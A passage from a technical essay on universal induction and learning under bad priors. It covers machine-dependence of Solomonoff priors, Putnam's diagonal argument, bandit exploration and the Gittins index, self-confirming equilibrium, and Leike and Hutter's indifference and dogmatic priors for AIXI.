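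He adds that, even with both machines fixed, for any two universal priors there are infinite sequences on which their predictions never converge. These sequences can't be computable, because on a computable sequence both learners eventually give the right bit a probability close to 1. They also have probability zero under every computable rule for generating data. A defender can reasonably treat them as harmless, so the more serious worry is about short records.

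### Three machines at step 201

Suppose that on machine U the program for "nothing changes" takes 20 bits and the program for "swap at 201" takes 40, because it has to specify the reversal and when it happens. Machine V has the swap built in, so the program for it is short, but V requires a 1,000-bit password to run any other program. Machine W runs programs as U does, except that it inverts every output bit after the 200th. W is universal too, since a program can invert those bits in advance and W will turn them back.

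| Machine | Bits for "nothing changes" | Bits for "swap at 201" | Chance that A pays at step 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 20 | 40 | 0.999999 |
| V | 1,020 | 20 | about 10^-301 |
| W | 40 | 20 | 0.000001 |

The last column considers only these two hypotheses, whose relative weights the record leaves unchanged.

If nothing changes, the learner with machine V can lose up to 1,020 bits, and it stays within that bound. It loses about 20 bits over the first 200 steps and the other 1,000 at step 201. No theorem about total loss can therefore guarantee that the users of U and V agree after 200 steps.

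Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any short string and any finite continuation, some universal machine predicts that continuation. But they regard such machines as a philosophical nuisance. A machine that makes a complicated string look simple must have that string built into it, and its designer must have known the string already. They assume that natural machines can simulate one another using only a short interpreter.

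That answer works well against V but less well against W. The interpreter that turns U into W needs only the instruction "invert everything after bit 200", which takes perhaps a few dozen bits, and W's designer needs to know nothing about the record except its length. Yet at step 201, W's user is as confident of a punishment as U's user is of a reward. W's basic vocabulary is "plus" and "minus", in the sense of the earlier example, so this is Goodman's problem again. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists the grue problem among those that Solomonoff's theory should be shown to overcome, and concedes that the attempt might reveal a catch. Anyone who rejects W as unnatural needs a reason other than the interpreter's length, and Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that no rigorous definition of a natural machine exists.

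As a practical remedy, the defenders can also lengthen the record. Hutter suggests putting everything already known, perhaps the whole of science, in front of the new data and predicting how the combined string continues. Reasonable machines should mostly agree about a string that long. In practice this must help a great deal, since most of what people know about levers and rewards comes from outside any one experiment. But it doesn't prove that the machines will agree, because a machine like W can start inverting at bit one billion and one instead of bit 201, with an interpreter only a couple of dozen bits longer.

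A further result limits the errors still to come after a given record. The bound depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the true environment to someone who already has the record. Hutter illustrates this with an endless repetition of one image whose complexity is a million bits. The total bound allows about a million errors, which is useless, but after the learner has seen the image once, the true rule is "repeat that" and the new bound is small. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that this accounts for Hume's principle of uniformity without assuming it, since the bound is tight when the future resembles the past and loose when it doesn't. That seems right, but the machine still determines what counts as a short description, and for the user of W, the short way to continue the record is the reversal.

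Even on an ordinary machine, the probability that the universal prior gives to a failure depends on when the failure would occur. After n rewards in a row, this probability is roughly 2^(-K(n)), where K(n) is the complexity of the number n, so it is larger when n is easy to describe. Rathmanner and Hutter note that the learner gives failure a higher probability after 1,000,000 successes than after 982,093, though both probabilities are tiny. They defend this by pointing to the many processes that follow simple numbers, such as the doubling of cells in an embryo. Hutter mentions the software failures that people expected on 1 January 2000. He adds that somebody who has lost count of the successes would average over the possible values of n, which smooths out the peaks in the probability of failure.

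### Simplicity and dominance

Many people find Solomonoff induction attractive because it seems to justify Ockham's razor. Rathmanner and Hutter derive the preference for simplicity from indifference. Suppose the world runs on a program of at most 30 bits, and every 30-bit string is equally likely. A 10-bit program can be padded with any 20 further bits, so it accounts for 2^20 of the strings, while a 25-bit program accounts for only 2^5. Short programs therefore get more weight, even though all the strings were weighted equally. Rathmanner and Hutter call this a fundamental justification of the razor.

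Hutter also argues that no other reasonable prior could do much better. If a k-bit program can compute the weights of another prior, the weight 2^(-K) is always at least about 2^(-k) times the other prior's weight, so switching to that prior can improve the loss bound by only about k bits. He also notes that, for most environments, a number of errors proportional to complexity is unavoidable. For example, there are 2^20 sequences that begin with any 20 bits and continue with 0s forever. Whatever a predictor guesses at each of the first 20 steps, it is wrong for half of the sequences still possible, so it averages ten errors.

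Sterkenburg accepts the mathematics but doubts that the results have anything to do with simplicity. Everything the theory proves about good prediction follows from dominance, which requires only that each hypothesis has some positive weight. He cites a theorem that we get the same family of universal priors if we replace the coin flips that feed the machine with almost any other computable source of randomness, or start from a mixture with any computable positive weights. Someone could give a long, complicated hypothesis half the total weight and still have a universal prior with the same kind of guarantee.

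He also observes that every predictor is biased towards simplicity on some measure. A string with probability p can be given a code of about log₂(1/p) bits, so the strings to which a predictor gives high probability have short codes in the matching scheme. For example, the fair-coin prior matches the scheme that writes every string out in full. Describing a predictor as biased towards simplicity is therefore not very informative unless the code is also specified.

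This seems to be the stronger side of the argument, at least about what the theorems show. Weights that sum to 1 over an endless list must shrink toward zero, so every such prior favours a few hypotheses over nearly all the rest. The loss bound is lower when the true hypothesis is among those few. If the world is simple by the standards of ordinary programming languages, a learner that uses one will do well quickly, but the bound doesn't establish that the world is simple in this way.

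### Putnam's diagonal argument

The universal prior is uncomputable, and in 1963 Hilary Putnam gave an argument that shows why no cleverer design could avoid this. He aimed it at Carnap's inductive logic. Putnam wanted two things from a universal method of induction: that it eventually catch on to every computable pattern, and that it be computable itself. He showed that no method can do both. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof:

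1. Take any computable predictor and work out the probability it gives to a 1 as the first bit.
2. If that probability is one half or less, make the first bit 1. Otherwise make it 0.
3. Show the predictor this bit, work out its probability for the next one, choose the next bit by the same rule, and continue forever.

The resulting sequence is computable, because a program can run the predictor and apply the rule. But the predictor gives every bit in the sequence a probability of one half or less, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step. Another predictor, which runs the construction, has zero loss.

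The sequence 101010… defeats Laplace's rule because each bit is the one to which the rule gives the lower probability, with ties going to 1. The rule first gives a 1 a probability of one half, so the first bit is 1. The probability then rises to 2/3, so the second bit is 0. That returns it to one half, so the third bit is 1, and the pattern repeats. This sequence is also the two-action record under the alternating timetable. Laplace's rule predicts the record very well when applied separately to each action. Applied to the whole string, it loses about 203.5 bits over the 200 steps, slightly more than the 200 bits lost by giving every bit a probability of one half.

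A mixture of Laplace's rule and a predictor that expects alternation would soon learn this sequence. But the mixture is also computable, so the construction yields another sequence that it fails to predict.

Putnam's argument also blocks a defence of universal induction that Sterkenburg compares to one by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Reichenbach thought that nobody can show induction will succeed whatever nature does, but that perhaps it succeeds if any method does. The loss bound seems to support this claim for a mixture of all computable predictors, because the mixture loses at most a constant more than each of them on every sequence, even an uncomputable one. But by Putnam's argument the mixture is not itself computable, so it isn't available if people can use only computable methods.

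One attempt to avoid Putnam's argument uses Solomonoff's theory, in the form that Leonid Levin made rigorous, which requires less than computability. A program can approximate the prior probability of any string from below, with estimates that only rise towards the true value. But a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities. As both estimates rise, their ratio can go up or down, and Sterkenburg proves that no program can approximate the predictions from below. A program can produce guesses that converge to the right value, but its user never knows how close they are. Anyone who needs a forecast by a deadline must stop the program early. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

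Defenders of Solomonoff's theory accept that it is uncomputable and adopt his description of it as a "gold standard". Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect chess. Searching every line of play to the end would give optimal moves, and no computer will ever do it, but the programs that beat world champions approximate that search. They argue that in practice there is little difference between a calculation that is impossible and one that would outlast the universe.

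Some approximations work. Context tree weighting, for example, averages over all models of a certain kind that predict the next bit from the last few. The number of these models grows doubly exponentially with the maximum number of previous bits they can use, yet the algorithm computes the average efficiently.

Sterkenburg objects that the standard gives almost no guidance. Any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal machine and resource limits. The advice then amounts to little more than "include as many hypotheses as possible", and he questions whether that required so much mathematics. The chess comparison has a related weakness. Better chess searches approach a single answer because the rules settle which positions are won, but different universal machines define different ideal predictors. At step 201, the ideal predictors for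 U and W make almost exactly opposite predictions.

### Two answers that conflict

Critics of Solomonoff induction object that the choice of machine is arbitrary, and its defenders reply that the universal priors for different machines converge. Critics also object that the prior is uncomputable, and defenders reply that computable methods can approximate it. Sterkenburg reports that the philosopher Neth posed a dilemma in 2023, arguing that defenders cannot give both replies at once.

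Universal priors converge because each dominates the other, and that depends on their giving positive probability to every computable sequence. By Putnam's argument, a computable approximation gives probability zero to at least one computable sequence, and two approximations may miss different ones. Neither then has to dominate the other, so the merging theorem no longer guarantees that they will come to agree, even on data from a computable source.

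Sterkenburg's observation implies that Laplace's rule and its mixture with the alternating predictor each count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction on some machine. On the sequence 101010…, the mixture becomes almost certain of each next bit while Laplace's rule stays near one half, so their predictions never converge, however much data they share.

Requiring acceptable approximations to agree about which sequences have probability zero would restore convergence, but everyone would then have to rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance. This assumes more about the world than computability, and universal induction was meant to avoid such assumptions.

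Another reply is that a person holds the universal prior and uses the approximations only to estimate what it implies, as an engineer uses a rounded value of π. This reply is consistent, and under it the convergence theorem still applies to the person's beliefs. But it is hard to see what would make it true that a person, or any other finite system, holds an uncomputable prior when everything it says and does follows from a computable one.

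The dilemma counts against Rathmanner and Hutter's claim that the universal prior is "completely objective". It is not an objection to using computable mixtures, which keep the loss bound for every predictor they contain. That bound is often all anyone needs. Subjective Bayesians can accept the dilemma without changing their position, because they never expected agreement without shared assumptions.

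### The next bit arrives anyway

Despite these difficulties, a learner that only predicts has an advantage. The user of machine W is very confident that a punishment will come at step 201. Action A is taken anyway, because the actions follow the timetable, and the reward that arrives rules out the swap hypothesis. The mistake adds about 20 bits to the learner's prediction loss, but it also gives the learner the evidence it needed.

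This happens at every step, because the data don't depend on the forecast. Two learners with opposite opinions see the same next bit, and every hypothesis that gave it a low probability loses weight in both their mixtures. A learner can't preserve a bad hypothesis by avoiding the data that would count against it. An error at one step also can't make later rewards unavailable, since the sequence continues regardless. The loss bound therefore needs no exploration, because the true hypothesis gains weight relative to its rivals whenever they predict worse, whether or not the learner tries to test it.

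A learner that chooses its own actions sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a prior that makes an action look bad can keep the learner from ever finding out that the action is good.

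## A two-armed bandit in which a rational learner stops experimenting

In a two-armed bandit, the learner pulls one of two arms at each step and sees only what that arm pays.

Suppose the learner knows that the first arm gives a reward of 0.6 on every pull. The second arm gives either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull, so a single pull would show which. The learner assigns probability p to the second arm always giving 1. The discount fraction is again 0.9, and values are again scaled so that a policy that collects 1 at every step has value 1.

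Staying with the safe arm has value 0.6. If the learner tries the unknown arm and it is good, the learner keeps pulling it, for a value of 1. If it is bad, the learner gets nothing for one step and then goes back to the safe arm, for a value of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Trying is therefore better when

p + 0.54(1 − p) > 0.6, which means p > 0.06/0.46 ≈ 0.13.

A learner that starts with p = 0.15 values the trial at 0.609, so it pulls the unknown arm. A learner that starts with p = 0.10 values it at 0.586, so it stays with the safe arm. If the unknown arm is good, the first learner collects 1 at every step and the second collects 0.6. The second learner's p stays at 0.10 because the safe arm's rewards provide no information about the unknown arm.

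The doubtful learner may be right not to try. Suppose 1,000 such learners each face a separate machine, and 100 of the unknown arms are good. If they all decline, their average value is 0.6, and if they all try, it is 0.586. Declining is the better policy for the group, even though 100 learners miss a good arm. If 500 of the arms were good, trying would average 0.77, and the learners would lose a lot by declining. But each would still receive the payments it expected, so it would have no evidence that its prior probability of 0.10 for a good arm was too low.

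More patience lowers the threshold. With a discount fraction of γ, the same calculation gives 0.6(1 − γ)/(1 − 0.6γ).

| Discount fraction | Probability above which the learner tries the unknown arm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.015 |
| 0.999 | 0.0015 |

A learner that cares only about the next step tries the arm only if it expects more than 0.6 from that one pull. A very patient learner will try it even if the chance that it is good is small, because it could keep pulling a good arm for many steps. But as long as the fraction is below 1, the threshold is above zero, so some priors still keep the learner from trying the arm.

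### Giving up on a good arm

The doubtful learner never tried the unknown arm, but a learner can also try both arms and still end up with the wrong one. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a shop that can charge either of two prices and doesn't know how likely a customer is to buy at each. Even if the shop follows the best Bayesian policy, it has a positive probability of settling for ever on the less profitable price.

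A noisier version of the example shows how this happens. The safe arm still pays 0.6. The other arm now pays either 1 or nothing at each pull, and the probability that it pays 1 is 0.8 if the arm is good and 0.2 if it is bad. Each payment from this arm quadruples the learner's odds that it is good, and each failure to pay divides those odds by four.

The smallest sensible experiment is to pull the unknown arm until failures outnumber payments by one, and then quit. With a discount fraction of 0.9, the steps before quitting make up on average 79 per cent of the discounted future if the arm is good, and the learner gains 0.2 per step over the safe arm. If the arm is bad, those steps make up only 15 per cent, and the learner loses 0.4 per step. The expected gain and loss balance when the probability that the arm is good is about 0.28. The learner should pull the unknown arm if the probability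 is higher than that, and go back to the safe arm for good if it is lower.

Suppose the learner starts at even odds and the arm is good. If the first pull fails, which happens one time in five, the learner's probability that the arm is good drops to 0.2 and the learner never pulls the arm again. If we also count the cases where the arm pays at first but failures later outnumber payments, the learner abandons the good arm a quarter of the time. With a discount fraction of 0.99, the learner keeps pulling until failures lead by three, so it abandons a good arm only one time in 64. With 0.999, the chance is one in 256.

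When it quits, the learner expects an average reward of 0.32 from the arm, but the true average is 0.8. De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, finds the same pattern in a person who must repeatedly choose between crossing long grass, which may hide a snake, and taking a long detour. The person doesn't know how common snakes are and learns about them only by crossing. De Lara proves that under the best policy the person switches at most once, from crossing to detouring, and only just after a snake appears. If snakes are in fact rare, someone who has switched overestimates the danger, because only a high estimate would have justified the detour, and they never cross again to bring it down. De Lara suggests that natural selection may have favoured people with these biases, since the biases follow from maximizing expected reward.

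### Pricing each arm separately

With several unknown arms, the learner seems to need a plan for every combination of results. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) repeats a story about a well-known researcher who was asked what he would say if told that somebody had solved the multi-armed bandit problem. He replied that it was not the sort of problem that anyone could solve. John Gittins had solved an important case in the 1970s by calculating a value for each arm separately.

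To find an arm's Gittins index, imagine that the learner has only that arm and a sure payment per step, and can switch to the sure payment whenever it likes. The index is the sure payment at which the learner is indifferent between pulling the arm and switching at once. For the arm that always pays 1 or always pays 0, with a discount fraction of 0.9, the index g satisfies

g = p + 0.9(1 − p)g, so g = p/(0.1 + 0.9p).

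This gives 0.526 for the learner with p = 0.10 and 0.638 for the learner with p = 0.15. The safe arm's index, 0.6, lies between them. The two learners' figures are far above the 0.10 and 0.15 they expect from a single pull, because the index includes the value of the information a pull provides.

Gittins proved that a policy is optimal if and only if it always pulls an arm with the highest index. The theorem requires the arms to be independent, so that results from one give no information about another, and an arm must not change while it isn't being pulled. For bandits that go on forever, the weight on each step's reward must also be a fixed fraction of the weight on the previous step's. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) points out that the result doesn't carry over to a fixed number of steps. The theorem also doesn't cover the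 gambler who believes that one factory made all the casino's machines, since that belief links the arms. Scully and Terenin show that the index often still works well outside the theorem's conditions, though no longer perfectly.

The arms' indices determine exactly which arm to pull, but each index depends on the learner's prior for that arm as well as the results from it. An arm's index therefore stays fixed while the learner pulls another arm. The learner returns to a neglected arm only if poor results lower the current arm's index enough.

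A learner of this kind would never have produced the two-action record. Suppose it starts with independent flat priors over the two success rates. If it tries A first, the reward raises A's index above B's, and since A keeps producing rewards, the learner never tries B. If it tries B first, it is punished, switches to A and stays there. Either way, it takes B at most once in 200 steps. The record contains 100 trials of B only because the actions followed a fixed timetable.

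Learners who disagree at step 201 of that record will soon see a result that bears on their disagreement. In the bandit, they disagree about an arm that one of them has rarely or never tried, and that learner's next result may have no bearing on the disagreement.

### Why optimal learners stop experimenting

Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2009), in *On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems*, give a short proof that a learner with a fixed discount fraction γ must eventually stop experimenting. They measure experimentation at each step by the expected reward the learner gives up by not taking the action that currently looks best. Under any optimal policy, the expected total experimentation over all steps is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the gap between the expected best and worst rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this total is at most 9 for γ = 0.9 and at most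 99 for γ = 0.99.

The proof uses the fact that the learner can always stop experimenting and repeat the action that looks best now. If it gives up some immediate reward to experiment, it must expect the value of its future to rise enough to make up for the loss. That value can never exceed what a fully informed learner would get, which limits how much the learner can expect to sacrifice in total.

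Suppose that each arm's payments come from a fixed distribution and that no two arms have the same average. A learner that pulled two arms infinitely often would learn both averages. From then on, each pull of the worse arm would reduce the learner's expected earnings by roughly the same amount, and the total loss would grow without limit. An optimal learner therefore pulls all but one arm only finitely many times.

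Monica Brezzi and Tze Leung Lai had proved this in 2000 for independent arms, and Rosenberg and colleagues drop that assumption. The 2019 survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* quotes Brezzi and Lai describing their work as a generalization of Rothschild's result for two arms that each either pay or don't. They also extended a 1992 result by Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram, who allowed more general payments but assumed priors that give weight to only finitely many possibilities. The arm that the learner keeps may not be the best, because a finite run of results can be misleading.

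In an earlier paper, *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, Easley and Kiefer (1988) studied the question more broadly. Their learner's actions affect both its rewards and what it learns, and one action may also give information about others. Under general conditions, the learner's beliefs converge, but not always to the truth. The best policy leads to complete learning in some of these problems but not in others, where a learner that insisted on finding out everything would expect lower rewards.

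All these results depend on discounting. According to the survey, Frank Kelly proved in 1981 that the undiscounted form of the index rule leads to complete learning. This fits the table of thresholds, where the probability needed to justify a trial falls towards zero as the discount fraction approaches 1. Some bandit algorithms with worst-case guarantees also keep returning to neglected arms, regardless of which arm is best under a discounted Bayesian calculation.

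### How wrong can the prior be?

Many practical learners use Thompson sampling instead of computing the optimal policy. A Thompson sampler draws one possible environment at random according to the posterior weights and takes the action that would be best in it. In the first example, with p = 0.10, it would pull the unknown arm about one step in ten, so it would soon discover if the arm was good. With p at one in a million, it would take a million steps on average to try the arm once.

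According to *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025), Thompson sampling can be highly sensitive to its prior, especially if the prior assigns too low a probability to the best action being optimal. The usual guarantees assume a diffuse prior that ensures enough exploration. Without one, the average loss per step may never fall to zero in the worst case.

A smaller error in the prior may do little harm. *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery* (2026) tuned an experiment on the assumption that the arms' average payments centre on 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Varying the true standard deviation from 0.09 to 0.21, or moving the true centre, caused only a small loss over a wide range. These errors were moderate, though, and none amounted to near-certainty that a good arm was bad.

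*Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) shows how abruptly the harm can begin. Its learner isn't Bayesian, but old data from a related problem act much like a prior. The better arm has a true mean reward of 0.6 and the worse one 0.5. The learner has 500 old results for each arm and assumes that the better arm's mean reward is now at most 0.05 above its average in the old data. If that old average was 0.49, the learner caps its estimate at 0.54, which is too low but still above 0.5, so it finds the better arm. If the old average was 0.40, the cap is 0.45, and the learner pulls the worse arm on almost every round. The damage is smaller when the old data come from a learner that was also pursuing rewards, because that learner mostly avoided the better arm and left few misleading results about it.

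Priors can also help. In a dosing problem for the chemotherapy drug 5-FU, *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) found that an informed prior cut Thompson sampling's total loss by a factor of 1.8, compared with the same method without that information. The paper also gives a formula that a designer can use before the first dose to calculate how much a confidently wrong prior would hurt performance.

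A learner that won't experiment can still learn from someone else's experiments. If the learner with p = 0.10 could watch the one with p = 0.15, a single pull would show both of them which arm is better. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) compared Thompson samplers with different priors, each about as strong as five imaginary observations. The gap in performance was harder to detect when the samplers shared their data. The paper suggests this was probably because the shared data helped the sampler with the worse prior correct it sooner.

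### Moves that nobody makes

In games, the untried action is often one that another player would respond to. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines a situation in which each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are right about everything that happens during play. The beliefs may be wrong about how the others would respond to moves that nobody makes.

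Suppose Ann and Ben each earn 1 per round while a truce lasts. If either breaks it, Carla punishes one of them, but she can't tell who was responsible. Whoever breaks the truce gets 3 if Carla punishes the other and 0 if she doesn't. Ann is sure that Carla would punish her, and Ben is sure that Carla would punish him. So both keep the truce, and neither finds out whom Carla would punish.

Ann and Ben can't both be right. If Carla would punish Ann with probability q, Ann gains by breaking the truce whenever q is below 2/3, and Ben gains by breaking it whenever q is above 1/3, so at least one of them would gain whatever q is. The truce therefore can't last in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy must be a best reply to what the others would really do. It lasts here because Ann and Ben hold conflicting beliefs that nothing in their experience contradicts. Extra conditions on beliefs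 that would rule out such cases are surprisingly hard to specify. Fudenberg and Levine proposed a set of conditions, but Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample.

Fudenberg and Levine (2008) later pointed out that wrongly optimistic beliefs are easier to correct than wrongly pessimistic ones. A government that is too optimistic about a new policy may adopt it and learn from the results that it was wrong, but a player who is too pessimistic about a move avoids it and gets no such results. Likewise, a bandit learner that overrates the unknown arm loses some reward on one pull and discovers its mistake, while one that underrates the arm may never find out.

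In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) considered players in an infinitely repeated game who know their own payoffs and update their beliefs about one another by Bayes' rule. If their beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others actually use, the players eventually predict the course of play accurately and play according to a Nash equilibrium. In the two-player version, each player must give positive probability to the other's actual strategy, a condition Kalai and Lehrer call a "grain of truth".

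A grain of truth doesn't ensure that a learner will experiment. The learner with p = 0.10 has one and still never tries the other arm. The theorem guarantees accurate predictions only of the play that occurs, so players can remain wrong about responses they never provoke.

The condition is also hard to meet. For example, a player who predicts the opponent's moves by Laplace's rule gives probability zero to an opponent who strictly alternates, and never learns the pattern. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) examines learners whose priors exclude the truth in this way and whose actions affect their data. Such a learner can settle on an action only if that action is best under the beliefs that, of those its prior allows, best fit the data the action produces. Several actions may meet this condition, and the learner's initial beliefs can make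 it almost certain to settle on a particular one.

Widening the prior isn't enough to guarantee a grain of truth. Suppose two players each give weight to every strategy that a program could carry out. The best reply to such a broad belief may be a strategy that no program can carry out, and then each player's prior leaves out the strategy the other actually uses. Leike avoided this problem by constructing a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about the class itself. Players that use Thompson sampling over this class come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, even in a computable game whose rules they don't know at the start.

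## AIXI with a badly chosen universal prior

The bandit learners considered only a handful of possibilities, whereas AIXI gives some weight to every environment in a very broad computable class. AIXI also plans perfectly given its beliefs, but it may still never find the better action. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior, but that AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment.

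Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that AIXI's behavior depends heavily on its universal prior by constructing two bad ones. The first gives the agent no reason to prefer any action to any other. The second makes it follow whatever computable policy the prior's designer picked, as long as that policy keeps bringing in a little reward.

### The indifference prior

The first construction requires an agent with a finite lifetime m, meaning its discount weights are zero after step m. Suppose the agent has two actions, A and B. An ordinary universal machine U reads a program, receives the agent's actions one by one, and returns observations and rewards.

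Leike and Hutter build a second machine, U′, on which every program must begin with a key of m bits, one for each of the first m steps. If the bit for a step is 1, U′ swaps the action at that step (A becomes B and B becomes A) before passing it to the rest of the program. If the bit is 0, or the step comes after step m, U′ passes the action on unchanged. U′ is universal, because a key of m zeros makes it run any program exactly as U would.

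When m = 2, the program "A gives reward 1 and B gives reward 0" has four versions on U′, one for each key. They are the same length, so they have equal weight. The table shows the two rewards that follow from each pair of actions.

| Key | A then A | A then B | B then A | B then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 01 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 10 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
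| 11 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Every column contains the same four pairs of rewards in a different order, so every plan has an expected total of 1. Learning from the first step doesn't help. An agent that takes A and is rewarded knows that the first bit of the key is 0, but the second bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

The same argument works in general. For any program and any sequence of m actions, the 2^m keys together feed the program every possible sequence of m actions exactly once, so the sum over keys is the same whatever the agent does. Since this holds for every program, it holds for the whole mixture, and the first m observations and rewards are independent of the first m actions. Later rewards don't count towards the agent's objective, so it rates all policies equally, and its behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

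Suppose such an agent has a lifetime of 201 steps and has seen the two-action record, with A and B alternating. A program that gives a reward at every odd step, whatever the action, fits the record under all 2^201 keys. A program that rewards A and not B fits under only two keys, because the first 200 bits of the key must all be 0. Unless the first program is about 200 bits longer than the second, the agent concludes that the rewards alternate regardless of its actions. It expects the same reward at step 201 whether it chooses A or B.

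Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because its shortest program is longer than m bits. The construction also fails if the agent's lifetime is extended while the machine stays the same. They compare the construction to a weakness in Solomonoff induction, where the bound on the number of errors is useless for a sequence shorter than the bound. The second construction is harder to dismiss because it works for agents that always give some weight to future rewards.

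### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior makes the agent nearly certain that disobeying a particular policy leads to what Leike and Hutter call hell, a reward of 0 at every step for ever. The construction has three steps:

1. Choose any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and a small positive number ε.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as every action is the one π would take. At the first action that departs from π, ν pays 0, and it pays 0 at every later step whatever the agent does.
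3. Define the new mixture as ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

The environment ν belongs to the class because π is computable and a program can approximate ξ from below. The new prior is universal because it gives each environment at least ε/2 times its weight under ξ. The two coefficients sum to less than 1, which the definition allows. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.

Suppose the agent has followed π so far. Then ν and ξ gave its history h the same probability, and the posterior weight of ν is

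½ν(h) / [½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)] = 1/(1 + ε).

While the agent follows π, the weight of ν stays at its initial value, because ν and ξ disagree only about what happens after the agent departs from π.

Now compare the agent's options. If it keeps following π, ν and ξ predict the same future, so the value of doing so is simply V(π, ξ, h), the value that ξ gives to π. If it departs, it gets nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so departing is worth at most

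[1/(1 + ε)] · 0 + [ε/(1 + ε)] · 1 = ε/(1 + ε).

This is less than ε. Whenever ξ expects more than ε from π, the action that π recommends is therefore the only optimal one.

A designer can use this to make AIXI imitate almost any policy, including one that does nothing. With a discount fraction of 0.9, everything after the next 44 steps carries less than 1 per cent of the weight. There are only finitely many histories of that length, and ξ gives π a positive value after each of them. If ε is smaller than the smallest of these values, AIXI will copy π for 44 steps whatever happens. In every environment, its value at the start is then within 0.01 of π's. (An agent like this can score close to the minimum on an intelligence test that uses a different universal prior.)

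Leike later reworked the proof so that it no longer needs an environment that copies the whole mixture. The new proof pairs each environment with a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows π and gives reward 0 after any departure from it, then moves most of the prior weight to the twins. The problem therefore affects Bayesian agents with much narrower priors than AIXI's, provided that some of the environments they consider allow irreversible mistakes.

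People often compare this result to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominates a decision. In the LessWrong discussion *aixi can be arbitrarily bad*, one commenter asked whether AIXI could avoid the problem by ignoring probabilities below one in a billion. Another replied that this wouldn't help, because the prior gives hell a high probability. With ε = 0.01, ignoring small probabilities could only remove the agent's remaining doubts about hell.

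### The universal agent at step 201

In the two-action record, a punishment is a reward of 0. We first use a milder version, in which A always gave a reward of 0.9 and B always gave 0.1. Suppose the agent took A for the first hundred steps and B for the next hundred, and let π be the policy "take A a hundred times, then B forever". Suppose ξ comes from an ordinary universal machine, so that after 200 steps the expected reward under ξ is about 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B.

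An agent that used ξ as its prior would go back to A. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, departing from π is worth at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. Going back to A is worth about 0.9 × 0.0099 = 0.0089, while staying with B is worth 0.1. An agent with the dogmatic prior therefore takes B at step 201 and at every later step, as long as the expected value of B under ξ is above 0.01.

The hundred rewards from A make no difference because the agent was following π when it received them, so ν predicted them exactly as well as ξ did. An environment can depend on the whole history, so taking A at step 201, when π recommends B, counts as something the agent has never tried. In an ordinary bandit, A's past rewards would be evidence about its next reward, but under the dogmatic prior they are not evidence about the reward for departing from π.

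Machine W, which inverts every output bit after the 200th, also gives a strange prior, and an agent using it would take B at step 201 too. But that agent expects a high reward from B. When it gets a low one, it learns that it was wrong and can return to A at step 202, having lost one good reward. The dogmatic agent expects 0.1 from B and gets 0.1, so the reward gives it no evidence that it is wrong.

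Patience doesn't help here either. A patient bandit learner will try an unknown arm even if it is probably bad, because a failed trial wastes only one step, but in ν the agent loses all future reward after a failed trial. Going back to A is better than staying with B only if the agent gives ν a weight below 8/9, whatever the discount fraction.

A punishment of exactly 0 can free the agent. As B keeps giving zero reward, the reward expected from it under ξ falls, until the agent has so little to lose that even a small chance of escaping hell is worth taking.

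The original record, where A gave a reward of 1 and B gave 0, illustrates this. Suppose the prior with unknown fixed success rates stands in for ξ, and the agent cares only about the next reward. After k punishments, it expects a reward of 1/(k + 2) from B. Departing avoids hell with probability 1/101, and A then gives a reward of 1 with probability 101/102, so departing is worth 1/101 × 101/102 = 1/102. B is the better choice until the hundredth punishment, when the two are equal. After one more, B is worth 1/103, and the agent takes A.

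This agent would have chosen every action in the record by itself, including all hundred that were punished, whereas a learner that followed the Gittins index would have taken B at most once. A more patient agent would stay with B slightly longer, in case it started to give rewards. Once the agent takes A and receives a reward, that reward refutes the hypothesis ν, and the agent then acts on ξ alone.

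The punishment has to be reliable, though. In an example from the same LessWrong discussion, a dogmatic agent keeps printing "I am stupid". The commenter who proposed it thought that steady zero reward would eventually make the agent try something else, but that with a small enough ε, an occasional accidental reward might keep it printing. In the stand-in example, if B is rewarded once in fifty steps, it is worth about 0.02 in the long run. This is above 0.0099, so the agent could keep taking B indefinitely.

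### An agent that looks one step ahead

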